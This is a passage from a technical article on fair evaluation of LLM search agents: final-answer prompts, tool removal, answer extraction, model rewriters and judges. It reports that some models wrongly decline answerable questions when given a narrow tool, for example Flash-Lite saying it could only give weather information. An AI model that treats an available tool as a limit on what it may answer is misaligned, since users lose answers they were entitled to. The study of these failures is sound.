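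Another way to specify the format is with a schema, which describes the fields the reply must contain. OpenAI recommends its Structured Outputs feature for this instead of format instructions in the prompt. A schema can also push a model to guess. If the only field is a whole number for the year, the model has to fill it in even when it found no year, so the schema needs an explicit "not determined" option.

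### Only the unanswered runs, or all of them

Under conditional elicitation, the harness uses the final-answer turn only in runs that lack a natural answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* and *Dr.Credit* both use this method. It requires fewer model calls and cannot make an answer that the agent has already given worse. But the harness needs a definition of an answer. For example, the evaluator must decide in advance whether to accept "I could not find the year" as an abstention or ask again.

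Universal elicitation uses the turn in every run. Brute makes the extra call whether the agent stopped by itself or reached its limit. Every run then ends with the same request and, ideally, an answer in the same format. However, an agent that has already given the right answer, such as 1907, may take the second request as a hint that it was wrong and change its answer. If the harness saves both replies, the evaluator can at least count how often this happens.

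MiroFlow has separate components for writing the summary, depending on how the run ends. MiroMind's *Core Concepts* lists a SummaryGenerator, which summarises the agent's conversation, and an ExceedMaxTurnSummaryGenerator, which writes the summary when the agent has exceeded its maximum number of turns. Both are output processors, which run after the agent finishes. The output processors also include two answer extractors, one that looks for an answer in a marked box and one that uses a language model to find it.

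Separate components let the evaluator use a suitable prompt for each case. An agent that has finished its work does not need to be told that it is out of turns. But MiroMind's *Overview* promises a fair comparison in which only the model changes, not the tools or prompts. If the two summary prompts differ, every model has the same setup but not every run uses the same prompt, because a model that often reaches the turn limit will answer more often under the out-of-turns prompt. If that prompt also encourages guessing, such a model will guess more than one that usually finishes in time. MiroFlow keeps its agent prompts in configuration files that anyone can edit without touching the code, so the version number alone does not identify which wording produced a score.

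### What the prompt should ask for

Asking an agent for its final answer is a practice older than most current agents. LangChain, an early agent library, let developers choose whether an agent that reached its step limit returned a fixed notice that it had stopped or called the model one last time for an answer based on its steps so far. The script on Hugging Face has a longer prompt with detailed rules, such as leaving out units and articles, and allows the reply "Unable to determine". *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* uses only one sentence: "Please give your final answer now."

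That message is neutral about guessing, but telling a model to give its answer "now" may lead it to leave out a warning it would otherwise have included. This matters because the researchers fed agents false tool results and recorded whether their answers warned the user about a conflict. Only runs that reached the cap would be affected.

For the Harrow Point run, a neutral prompt could read:

> Tool use has ended, so please answer without searching or opening pages. The question was: in what year did the town of Harrow Point open its first public library? Base your answer on your work so far. End with a line that begins "Final answer:" and gives the year, or "not determined" if you cannot determine it.

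The prompt repeats the question because the original could be hundreds of messages back in a longer run. It does not mention either of the years on the page or suggest that the agent has failed. It also keeps the task's original rules. If a benchmark's instructions forbid answering from memory, as MEMENTO's do, the summary prompt should not allow it.

Small changes to the sentence about not knowing would make this a different test. The table shows the replies expected from a cooperative model in three versions of the run.

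| What the agent had found | Neutral prompt | "Give your best guess" | "Answer only if you are certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town's page with 1907, but no second source | 1907 | 1907 | 1907 or "not determined" |
| Two pages that give different years | Either year, or "not determined" | Either year | "Not determined" |
| Nothing about the library | "Not determined" | A year from memory or a plain guess | "Not determined" |

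If the summary prompt includes "only if you are certain", even the original run may produce no answer, because the agent was still looking for confirmation when the harness stopped it. If the wording is "best guess" instead, a model that found nothing can guess without lowering its score, as long as the grader treats wrong and missing answers alike.

Some developers use both approaches in sequence. The script on Hugging Face has a second prompt, now disabled, for when the first reply is "Unable to determine". It asks for an "educated guess" and forbids the model from saying that it doesn't know. MiroThinker's restarts follow the same pattern. As fatflowers notes, the harness discourages guessing until the last attempt.

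Zhang and colleagues require MEMENTO to end its reply with one line for the answer and another for its confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high" that corresponds to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. An evaluator can then decide how much confidence an answer needs to count, without running the agent again. This only works if answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be correct. MEMENTO's training rewarded accurate confidence levels, but a model without such training may choose "high" for nearly everything.

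## What models do when tools are taken away

The final-answer turn is based on the assumption that a model with enough evidence will answer once it can no longer search. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of how search agents fail, found the correct answer word for word in the retrieved text in 25.0% of failed runs. These are the runs that a final request could rescue, though some of the agents may have had no way to recognise the answer.

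Some models answer when their budget runs out. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on a source that kept returning useless results, and told them how many actions they had. The median answer came at the eighth action when they had 8 and at the sixteenth when they had 16. With the larger budget, they made about twice as many tool calls but were no more successful. However, these models knew the limit in advance, and an agent may behave differently when the harness removes its tools in the middle of a search.

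### Tools that stop a model from answering

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, in which a model gets a tool it doesn't need. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subject areas, with one tool for each area. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as a request to convert 100 dollars to euros. The other is on the same subject but needs information the tool can't provide, such as the euro's currency code.

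Six models were tested under four conditions. One used the questions that need the tool, to check that the models could use it. The other three used the questions that don't need it: with no tool, with the tool available, and with the tool available just after the model had used it in the same conversation. The models answered 98.2% of these questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

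| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, tool available (%) | Trials with a tool call (%) | Correct, tool available after earlier use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 94.4 |
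| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 99.2 |

(The column of tool calls refers to the condition in which the tool was available without earlier use.)

Flash-Lite lost 76.0 points but called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Even if every call led to a wrong answer, it failed without calling the tool in at least 68.8% of trials. In one example, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. Llama called the tool in most trials, so needless calls probably explain more of its losses.

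If tools have the same effect at the end of a run, removing them will help some models far more than others. Flash-Lite and Grok were 0.2 points apart without a tool and 76.6 points apart with one. An evaluator who blocks tool calls but leaves the tool definitions in the request might therefore measure how each model reacts to a list of tools it can't use. It is easy to leave the definitions in by accident. vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, includes them in the prompt by default even when the tool-choice setting is "none", according to its *Tool Calling* documentation. The operator has to set a separate option to leave them out.

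The summary prompt may also help. Paturi and colleagues repeated their experiment with a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit the questions a model may answer. With the tool available, Llama's accuracy rose by 45.6 points, Flash-Lite's by 41.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 27.8, while Grok's fell by 2.4. The instruction also reduced some useful calls, and GPT-OSS 20B's tool use on questions that needed a tool fell from 94.4% to 72.4%. This drop doesn't matter in a final-answer turn, where the evaluator wants no more calls. But the instruction also directs the model to answer from its own knowledge, which some benchmarks forbid. A safer version would be "You can answer without tools, using what you have already found."

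This evidence about final-answer turns is indirect. The questions needed no tools, and the models could nearly always answer them from memory, whereas a search agent's last request concerns a question it has just researched over many calls. A final-answer turn combines a history of tool calls with a request that offers no tools, and none of the four conditions did this. The closest condition left the tool available after one successful call, and its effect was mixed. With the earlier call, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool became available, but they lost 232 others that had survived. Each model was also tested on each pair only once per condition, and none of the six models is newer than 2025.

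### Twenty rounds of searching, then no tools

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Each model searched the BrowseComp-Plus document collection for up to 20 rounds. The harness then asked for a final answer in a request without tools.

The researchers varied how much help the agents got. Some agents searched unaided. Others found a page with the answer at the top of their first search results. The rest started with a passage in their context, either a neutral one or a "decisive" one that contained what the agent needed to answer. In half of the runs, the conversation also included a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier. Nemotron completed 203 runs on 26 questions, and Qwen3.5 completed 199 on 25.

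Nemotron left 118 of its 203 runs without an answer that the scoring program could read. Of those 118 replies, 92 were empty and 23 had the answer line in bold, which the program did not accept. Qwen3.5 left 50 of 199 runs without a readable answer. None of its replies were empty, but 31 ended in repeating text and 4 had the answer line in bold. Most of these failures (106 of Nemotron's 118 and 43 of Qwen3.5's 50) came after the model had used all 20 search rounds. A last request therefore does not reliably produce an answer, though these counts cover only failures and so do not give a recovery rate.

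Nemotron completed 51 runs with the decisive passage in its context from the start. In 19 of them, it still searched until the limit and then returned no text when the harness asked for its answer, so a lack of evidence does not explain its behaviour.

In a separate test, the researchers gave Nemotron the same questions and passages but no tools at any point, and it answered correctly 93 times out of 104. On nine of the questions, its replies averaged eight tokens, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the empty replies. The position of the passage doesn't explain them either. When the researchers put decisive passages in the system message, as in the search runs, Nemotron was less accurate but gave a readable answer all 36 times. The long search history is a more likely cause. A formatting problem on the server is also possible, since the last request in the search runs contained many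 old tool calls but offered no tools.

Qwen3.5 made much better use of the decisive passage. In runs with that passage, it searched about half as much as in its other runs, and only one of its failures at the round limit occurred there. Nemotron was right in 41% of its runs with the passage and Qwen3.5 in nearly 90%. Among runs with a readable answer, the figures were 81% and 96%, so the gap of almost 50 points across all runs with the passage comes largely from Nemotron's failure to deliver answers. The 81% and 96% figures may overstate ability, though, as Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy on the questions it answered did.

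The experiment was small, with one run per question in each condition. The researchers also switched off both models' extended reasoning and capped each reply before the final one at 4,096 tokens. Different settings might produce fewer failures or different ones.

### How often models decline to answer

Pagadala and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment without search. They gave four models passages to read and recorded how each response ended across 26,665 combinations of question, passages and conversation. In most of these, the assistant or the user had already suggested a wrong answer taken from the model's own earlier attempt.

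When the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer, Google's Gemma-4-31B abstained in 57.8% of responses, Qwen3.5 in 41.8%, gpt-oss-120b in 31.9% and Nemotron in 0.6%. When the passages contained the answer, no model abstained in more than 2.4%. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered wrongly without evidence, so the question sets differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

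Nemotron almost never declined to answer in this experiment, but it often returned an empty reply after a long search. These empty replies are probably not abstentions, and an evaluator who counted them that way would misdescribe the model's behavior.

Earlier messages also affect how often a model abstains, and the effect differs between models. When the conversation included a confident but wrong statement by the assistant, Gemma's abstention rate on the passages without the answer fell by 31.9 points. In most of the cases where it stopped abstaining, it repeated the wrong answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points, while Gemma's barely changed. By the final-answer turn, a long transcript often contains the agent's own early guesses, so two agents given the same summary prompt can differ in how readily they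 abstain because of what they wrote 50 messages earlier.

This experiment also gave the model an extra turn if its response reached the limit of 16,384 tokens or lacked a readable answer line. The harness kept the response and added a message that began "Please stop here and give your final answer now." The model then had up to 512 tokens to reply, and a readable answer from this turn replaced its first response.

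The researchers checked whether the extra turn had affected one of their main results, the share of responses that repeated a confidently stated wrong answer although the passages contained the right one. That share was 9.1% whether or not they included the responses that models had completed in the extra turn. This suggests that the extra turn did not distort that result, but it is only weak evidence about final-answer turns in general. When the passages contained the right answer, at least 97.4% of each model's responses committed to a single answer, so the extra turn could change very little. The check does not cover the search runs, where unreadable replies were far more common.

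### Five ways the last turn can fail

A final-answer turn can fail in at least five ways, and each leaves a different sign in the transcript.

| Failure | What the transcript shows | Remedy to use for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | No text, a normal stop signal and very few output tokens | Ask once more in a new user message |
| Attempted tool call | A tool call, an error signal or text that imitates a call | Ask once more and repeat that tool use has ended |
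| Repetition | The same words over and over, usually up to the token limit | Run the request once more with the same settings |
| Wrong format | An answer that a person can read but the scoring program can't | Accept harmless variations, or ask once for the answer in the right format |
| Abstention | A readable reply that the answer could not be determined | Record it as an abstention |

The evaluator should write these rules before the runs begin and apply each one whenever its sign appears, without checking whether the reply is correct. Investigating only a favourite model's failures, or only the surprising ones, will give that model more chances than the others. Saving the first reply along with any retry also helps, because the same remedy can work much better for one model than another.

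Another option is to apply no remedy. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests whether search agents refuse questions for the right reason, allows eight searches. If an agent uses them all without giving a substantive reply, the harness does not prompt it again and records the empty ending as a separate outcome. This treats every model alike and separates empty endings from wrong answers, but it loses any answer the agent could have given from the evidence it had found.

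**Empty replies.** Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that its model, Claude, can return an empty reply, typically after a tool result. These replies are two or three tokens long, have no content and end with the normal signal for a finished turn. One cause is a harness that adds text straight after each tool result. Claude then follows the pattern in the history, where user text always comes next, and ends its turn. A harness that reports the remaining budget after every search might therefore cause empty replies without anyone noticing. Anthropic advises developers to fix the message structure first and, if that fails, to add a new user message such as "Please continue". Sending the empty reply back unchanged does not work, because Claude still treats its turn as complete.

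An evaluator should also check the token count. If the text is empty but the model generated thousands of tokens, it may have used its entire token limit on hidden reasoning. In that case, all the models should get the same higher limit.

Blocking tools in the request does not always stop a model from trying to use them. In *How do I terminate a langchain style loops in Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer asked Gemini to echo three names with a tool and then add 3 and 3. After two echoes, the developer set function calling to "NONE". Instead of an answer, the API returned UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL, which Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* defines as a tool call from the model when the request had no tools enabled. The developer concluded that the setting rejects a call after the model makes it but does not prevent it. This is a single report about a toy task, and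 the model still had one name left to echo, though a search agent at its limit often has unfinished work too.

The developer found two ways around the problem. The first, a user message that forbade function calls and threatened terrible consequences, worked fairly consistently. The second was to require a call to a tool named "complete_task", whose argument is the final answer. Using either one only for Gemini would be unfair to the other models. The required tool is the better choice for a comparison, provided every model gets the same tool and its description allows "not determined" as an answer.

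Models also vary in how they handle a missing tool. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested models on conversations in which the user asks for something that requires a function the harness has temporarily withheld. The model should say that the function is unavailable. GPT-5.4 did so at some point in 65.5% of conversations, GLM 5.1 in 37.0% and gpt-oss-20b in 3.5%. Hammer-2.1-7B, a model trained specifically for tool calling, never did. Some models failed by skipping the step rather than attempting the call. But of 78 failures checked for xLAM-2-8b, another tool-calling specialist, 92.3% were calls to the missing function, including a stock order with every argument filled in correctly.

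Zhao and colleagues then tried a retry like the one in the table. When a model made a suspicious call, the harness removed it and prompted the model again, with an instruction not to call a tool that turn. The share of conversations with a proper refusal rose from 65.5% to 89.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 12.5% to 48.5% for ToolACE-2-8B, but only from 10.0% to 18.0% for xLAM-2-8b and from zero to 0.5% for Hammer. Some of these gains are not real improvements, because the retry often came at a turn where a tool call was right. In 43 of the 74 ToolACE conversations that gained a refusal, the refusal appeared only at such turns. The test also counts a refusal as a success, whereas on a final-answer turn the model is supposed to answer. The results still show that the same retry can help some models much more than others.

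Prefilling the reply largely prevents both empty replies and tool calls. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, the researchers replayed runs that had reached the step limit without an answer and opened each reply with an answer tag. This recovered an answer from about 93% of the runs, counting any answer, including guesses.

**Repetition.** A reply that loops usually ends at the token limit, so the stop signal alone can't distinguish it from a long answer that was cut off. The evaluator has to read the text or have a program check it for repeated passages. Raising the token limit can help an unfinished answer but would only lengthen a loop. Rerunning the request can help with a loop if the model samples with some randomness, as Qwen3.5 did in these experiments. Without randomness, the same loop will probably return.

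**Wrong format.** In the runs with the decisive passage, the parser rejected four correct answers from Nemotron because the answer line was in bold type. Counting them would have raised its total from 21 to 25. A more tolerant parser can fix this without another model call. Asking the model to correct its own format may be unfair to some models. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark on electrical power systems, allows one format correction while the agent still has its tools. Once the agent has used up its tool calls or its 300 seconds, the harness disables the tools, asks for the best answer from the evidence already collected and allows no further correction. The rule is the same for every model, but one that often runs out of time gets fewer chances to fix its format. PowerBench records whether a run exhausted its budget separately from whether the answer was right, so an evaluator can check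 how much this affects the results.

**Abstention.** "Not determined" is a valid reply to a neutral summary prompt, and whether to press the model for a guess is a separate decision. A reply such as "I cannot search for this at the moment" only looks like an abstention, because it describes the agent's missing tools rather than its evidence. Flash-Lite's claim that it could only provide weather information is similar. In the Harrow Point run, a reply like this would leave out 1907 even though the year is in the transcript. An evaluator could reasonably treat it as a failed turn and ask once more, as long as the same rule applies to every model that replies this way.

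## Reading and reformatting the answer before grading

To score a model's reply, the grader locates the answer in the text, normalises it by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as capitalisation, and compares it with the reference answer. The rule or second model that locates the answer is called the answer extractor. If extraction fails more often for one model than for another, their scores may differ even if the models are equally capable.

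### One reply under several rules

Suppose the agent in the Harrow Point run receives the neutral summary prompt and ends its reply with this line:

> Final answer: 1907, three years after the 1904 vote

A person would accept that. Suppose another model misreads the town's page and ends with this one:

> Final answer: 1904, though the present building dates from 1907

The table shows how five common rules would score the two replies.

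| Rule | Right reply (1907) | Wrong reply (1904) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer line must equal the reference | Fails | Fails |
| The answer line must contain the reference | Passes | Passes |
| The answer must be in a marked box | Fails, no box | Fails, no box |
| The last number in the text is the answer | Fails, reads 1904 | Passes, reads 1907 |
| A careful second model picks out the answer | Passes | Fails |

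The last-number rule gets both replies wrong. The two rules for the answer line extract the same text and differ only in how they compare it. Pagadala and colleagues accepted partial matches in some of their search runs, but only if the shorter text had more than three characters. This prevents an answer of 6 from matching inside 1968, but four-digit years can still produce partial matches. Normalisation can also cause errors. For example, a rule that strips all punctuation turns 2.5 into 25.

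If the model writes its answer inside the LaTeX command \boxed{}, the box marks where the answer starts and ends. A schema gives the answer its own field, so the remark about the vote would have to go elsewhere. Both methods depend on the model following the format, and evaluators often add a fallback for replies that don't follow it.

In the arithmetic tasks of *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the grader looks for a line marked "FINAL ANSWER" and otherwise takes the last number in the output. Taking the last number is sensible for a calculation, which usually ends with its result, but risky for a question about dates. Of the 25,200 runs with corrupted tool results, 237 still had no value that the grader could read. The researchers kept these in the total and counted them as runs in which the model had not repeated the false result, so each unreadable reply slightly improved a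 model's score.

Fallbacks for multiple-choice tests can be worse. *ABCD* (2026) explains that the standard code for MMLU-Pro, whose options run from A to J, falls back on the last of those letters that stands alone in the response. It would therefore read "After weighing these, I can't choose" as a choice of option I. *ABCD* uses the last sentence of the response as its final fallback and picks an answer at random if the model gives none. With ten options, a model that gave no answer would still be marked right about one time in ten.

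A second model can handle wording that no one anticipated. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses both methods. It first tries a series of regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, and then sends the question and the reply to GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini extracts an answer, that answer overrides the regular expressions' result. This helps because the last pattern, which looks for a letter after the word "answer" or "correct", would extract the "o" of "option" from "The correct option is B". However, GPT-4o-mini also receives the question, so it could answer the question itself instead of reporting what the other model wrote.

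A second model can also find answers where there are none. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) compared ways of extracting facts from a model's replies to fill a knowledge base. With patterns alone, about 27% of the extracted items were correct (a precision of 0.268). With a language model as the extractor, precision fell to 0.088, and it found a slightly smaller share of the correct items. Using the language model only when the patterns found nothing was almost as bad. The researchers suspect that the language model added poor answers rather than just catching unusual formats. If so, it was correct to extract nothing from those replies.

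### When the rule changes the ranking

In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied different extraction rules to the replies of five open-weight reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen3-8B scored highest under a strict rule that looked for phrases such as "Answer: X". When the rule also accepted phrases such as "X is the answer", Qwen3-14B scored highest. In one reply from Qwen3-32B, the strict rule found nothing, another rule took an answer from the model's reasoning, and a third took the letter C from a unit of measurement in one of the options.

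A much larger comparison, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026), separates failures to find the answer in a reply from failures to match it to the reference answer. It tested 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks and instructed them all to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. It scored the replies with regular expressions and standard matching rules, then compared the scores with labels from a large language model. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of a sample of those labels.

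On open-ended mathematics, the rules lowered Llama-3 70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, of which 29.0 came from replies that the extractor could not read. On questions about a passage, the extractor could read nearly all of Gemma-3 27B's replies, but the model still lost 28.7 points because its answers, though in the right place, were too wordy to match the reference. Llama's replies therefore needed a more tolerant extractor, while Gemma's needed a more tolerant comparison with the reference. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points and fell about 18 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B lost nothing and rose about six places.

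*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares automatic grading with human grading. On MMLU, Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B when answers were graded with regular expressions, but Qwen scored higher with both a language-model judge and human graders.

A crude grading rule doesn't always reverse a ranking. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) counted an answer as correct if the reference appeared in the first 50 tokens. Scores were generally lower than with a language-model judge, but the comparisons between models and methods came out the same. A crude rule distorts a ranking less when it affects every model about equally, and an evaluator has to check whether it does.

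### MiroFlow's 14-point gain

If a grading rule can't parse an answer, the evaluator can also have a model rewrite the answer in a format the rule accepts. Su and colleagues measured the effect of this in MiroFlow, with a GPT-5 agent on the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions for general AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 can rewrite the agent's final response (output processing) and can also write hints before the run that summarise the question's key entities, constraints and requirements (input processing).

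| Accuracy (%) | Without input processing | With input processing |
|---|---|---|
| Without output processing | 59.60 (3.34) | 62.63 (0.70) |
| With output processing | 73.94 (2.18) | 71.9 (1.21) |

The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. MiroFlow uses both kinds of processing by default. The validation set has 165 questions, so output processing alone added about 24 correct answers per run, well beyond the variation between runs. Input processing added 3.0 points by itself and subtracted 2.0 when output processing was already on, but either difference could be due to chance.

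Reformatting answers could plausibly raise GAIA scores by a large amount. According to *Memento: Fine-tuning LLM Agents without Fine-tuning LLMs* (2025, unrelated to the book-reading agent MEMENTO), the GAIA leaderboard ignores capitalization, punctuation, articles and extra spaces but otherwise requires an exact match. A correct answer inside a full sentence therefore scores zero. But o3 is a capable model and may have corrected some answers while rewriting them.

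Two of Su and colleagues' examples of agent errors show how hard it is to separate reformatting an answer from correcting it. One question asks for a list of vegetables in the exact spellings given. The agent shortened "fresh basil" to "basil", and the whole list was marked wrong. A rewriter that restored the missing word would be repairing the format, although it would need the question to determine that the word mattered. In the other example, the agent has to count the houses that will get a "sunset" awning. The awnings go on the backs of the houses, but the agent used the direction the fronts face and answered 4 instead of 8. If its last message had listed the addresses, a rewriter with the question could have corrected the number. GPT-5, the agent, would then get credit for a problem that o3, the rewriter, had solved.

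Su and colleagues attribute the gain to a consistent format and closer adherence to the task's instructions, but they did not test how much of it came from corrected answers. An evaluator could find out by saving the agent's final responses once and scoring them in several ways:

- Use GPT-5 as the rewriter instead of o3. Any gain that disappears came from using a different model, although GPT-5 would still get a second look at its own answer.
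- Give o3 the response and a general format rule, such as "a number without units", but not the question. It can then shorten an answer but has little to work with if it tries to solve the task again.
- Let o3 only copy words from the response, and have a program check that it did. This excludes new answers, but o3 could still choose between two that the agent had mentioned.
- Score the original and rewritten responses with a language-model judge that ignores wording. If o3 changed only the format, the gap should nearly vanish.

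MiroMind has published the complete traces of a 165-question GAIA run, which scored 73.94% according to MiroMind's documentation. If the traces include the agent's response before o3 rewrote it, anyone could try the last three controls without running the agent again.

Related experiments suggest that both kinds of gain are real. In Answer Regeneration, Jo and colleagues gave each model its own reasoning and the prefix "Answer:", and had it answer again without further reasoning. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model. Not all of this gain is format repair, because the extra call also obtained answers from replies whose reasoning had never finished. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model received a document and the values that an agent had extracted from it. Its corrected values matched the reference 80.5%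 of the time, compared with 73.3% for the agent's. The second model corrected content, but it had the source document, whereas o3 had only the agent's final response.

Most of MiroFlow's 14 points probably come from o3 fixing the answer's format, since it had no search results to work from. This remains a guess without one of these controls, and the 73.94% is best read as the score of GPT-5 and o3 together.

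### Repairing an answer without another model call

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, removed the second model. Their agent builds on the tree search in BAVT. After the search, the program constructs a refined version of the agent's answer from the same record. A fixed rule keeps the original answer unless the evidence directly supports the refined version and the expected gain outweighs the risk of making a correct answer wrong. This finalizer runs no new searches and makes no additional model calls.

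They measured the results with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "1907" and the agent answers "in 1907", P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. Deleting "in" raises F1 to 1 without changing what the agent claimed.

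On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, F1 rose at every budget they reported:

| Tool calls allowed | Output tokens allowed | F1 without the finalizer | F1 with the finalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.438 | 0.463 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.463 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.579 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.506 | 0.558 |

These gains of 2.5 to 5.2 points can't come from new evidence or a stronger model, but some come from changing the agent's answer rather than its wording. Fang and colleagues describe the successful repairs as "answer-form" corrections, though they include changing a yes to a no and switching between two options. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent concluded should count these changes separately from edits that only trim a phrase.

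The finalizer can't help when the agent has followed the wrong path or left a step of reasoning unfinished. Fang and colleagues give this as the reason for its weaker contribution on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. Their ablation doesn't fit that explanation well, because the finalizer accounts for a larger share of the method's total gain on MuSiQue (41.9%, a relative improvement of about 6%) than on Bamboogle (27.8%, a relative improvement of about 5%). The finalizer added nothing on HotpotQA.

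### When a judge can read the reply as it is

A language-model judge can make reformatting unnecessary. Given the question, the reference answer and the whole reply, it can accept "1907, three years after the 1904 vote" without anyone trimming it. This works when the reply gives a single answer and the task doesn't require a particular format. In that case, reformatting would only risk changing the answer. Reformatting is still useful if the evaluator has to use a benchmark's exact-match grader, for example to compare a score with a public leaderboard.

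*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) shows how much language-model judges can change scores. Each of 19 models could call a tool and then had to write its answer with tool choice set to "none", much as in a final-answer turn. A fixed rule checked whether the answer contained the value the tool had returned, and two language-model judges assessed the same records. On average, models used their tools properly in 71.05% of tasks by the rule alone and 75.02% by majority vote of the rule and the judges. Under the majority vote, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 7.5 points and Qwen3.5-9B lost 0.4, which moved Haiku from just behind Qwen to more than six points ahead.

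Judges also make errors, and they differ in strictness. Soni's Qwen judge scored models about six points lower on average than the GLM judge did. The gap was nearly the same for Qwen models as for others, so it was not favouritism. An evaluator who switched from one judge to the other between two tests would see scores change by about six points even if the models performed the same.

A weak judge model can be less accurate than a simple rule. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen-3 0.6B agreed with the reference labels on only 50.2% of replies to the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 89.0% for regular expressions. The larger Qwen-3 14B reached 99.1% there but 81.1% on SQuAD-v2, where the answers come from a passage, so a judge that is accurate on one kind of question needs to be checked again on another. The team also trained a 210-million-parameter classifier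 to judge replies. It matched the larger judges on most tasks and takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor.

A judge also needs a rule for replies that give more than one answer. A lenient judge may accept "1904 or 1907" because it contains the right year. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* has a separate label for replies that present both the true and the false value without choosing between them. Pagadala and colleagues similarly separate replies with no single answer from abstentions and technical failures. They also had Gemma grade gpt-oss's replies so that gpt-oss, the main judge, would not be the only judge of its own work.

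### Checking an extractor by hand

An evaluator can find most of these problems by reading a sample of replies from each model. A pooled sample could miss a fault that affects only one model. Each model's sample should include replies in which the extractor found nothing, replies that the grader scored as wrong and replies that it scored as right. The last group is easy to forget, but it would include any reply from which the last-number rule extracted 1907 by luck.

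The reader should not see the model's name, the extracted answer or the score. For each reply, the reader writes down the answer the model committed to, or notes that it gave none or several. Comparing these notes with the extractor's output reveals three kinds of error: the extractor missed an answer, took the wrong text, or found an answer in a reply that had none. If the evaluator then changes the rule, they need to rescore every model's replies, not just those of the model with the most errors.

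*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a small audit of extraction failures. After improving their extractor for a Korean dataset, the researchers read ten of the remaining failures for each model, 160 in all. Only two contained a valid answer that the extractor had missed, and the new scores barely changed the rankings. This is good evidence that missed answers were rare overall, but ten replies are too few to estimate the rate for any one model precisely. If a reader finds no errors in ten randomly chosen replies, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 50 replies, the limit falls to about 6%. The audit covered only failures, so it could not reveal cases where the extractor had taken the wrong text.

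The same method works for a judge, but overall agreement can overstate how well the judge performs. In the web-search part of *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, three people labelled 200 replies without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge agreed with the majority on 98.5% of them. But the study was about agents that repeat false information, and the judge missed 3 of the 31 replies that did so (nearly 10%). For the summarisation tasks, the three people all chose different labels for 29 of 155 replies. There may be no correct label for the judge to match in such cases.

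The reader should also check that the extracted text is part of an answer. In that study, the arithmetic grader found the corrupted value in 87 stored outputs from Muse-Glimmer-30B, but only 37 of them contained a separate answer to the user. A number elsewhere in the output might come from the model's working.

Sometimes a correct answer is marked wrong because the question doesn't make the required format clear. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a language model to rate how unclear a task's answer format is, from 0 for a precise format to 3 for one that caused a failure despite correct reasoning or would cause most reasonable interpretations to fail. Human auditors can use the same scale. If several models give the right year in different forms and the grader rejects most of them, the instructions probably need changing, and a more elaborate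 extractor would only hide the problem.

If the evaluator uses a rewriter, the audit also needs to compare each reply with its rewritten version. The reader notes whether the rewriter changed only the wording or also the answer, and whether a changed answer became right or wrong. Fang and colleagues define the harm from a rewrite as the amount by which it lowers the score, or zero if it doesn't. Totaling this harm separately distinguishes a rewriter that corrects 20 answers and spoils 6 from one that corrects 14 and spoils none, since both have a net gain of 14.

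## Testing whether the extra step changes the score

A final-answer turn can correct some runs and spoil others, so an evaluator has to count both to find out how it changed the score. The most reliable way is to score the same saved transcripts with and without the turn.

### What the change consists of

Suppose the grader counts an unscorable run as wrong. The score after the final-answer turn is then

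new score = old score + u·r·c + g − h

where

- u is the share of runs with no readable answer,
- r is the recovery rate, the share of those runs from which the turn obtains a readable answer,
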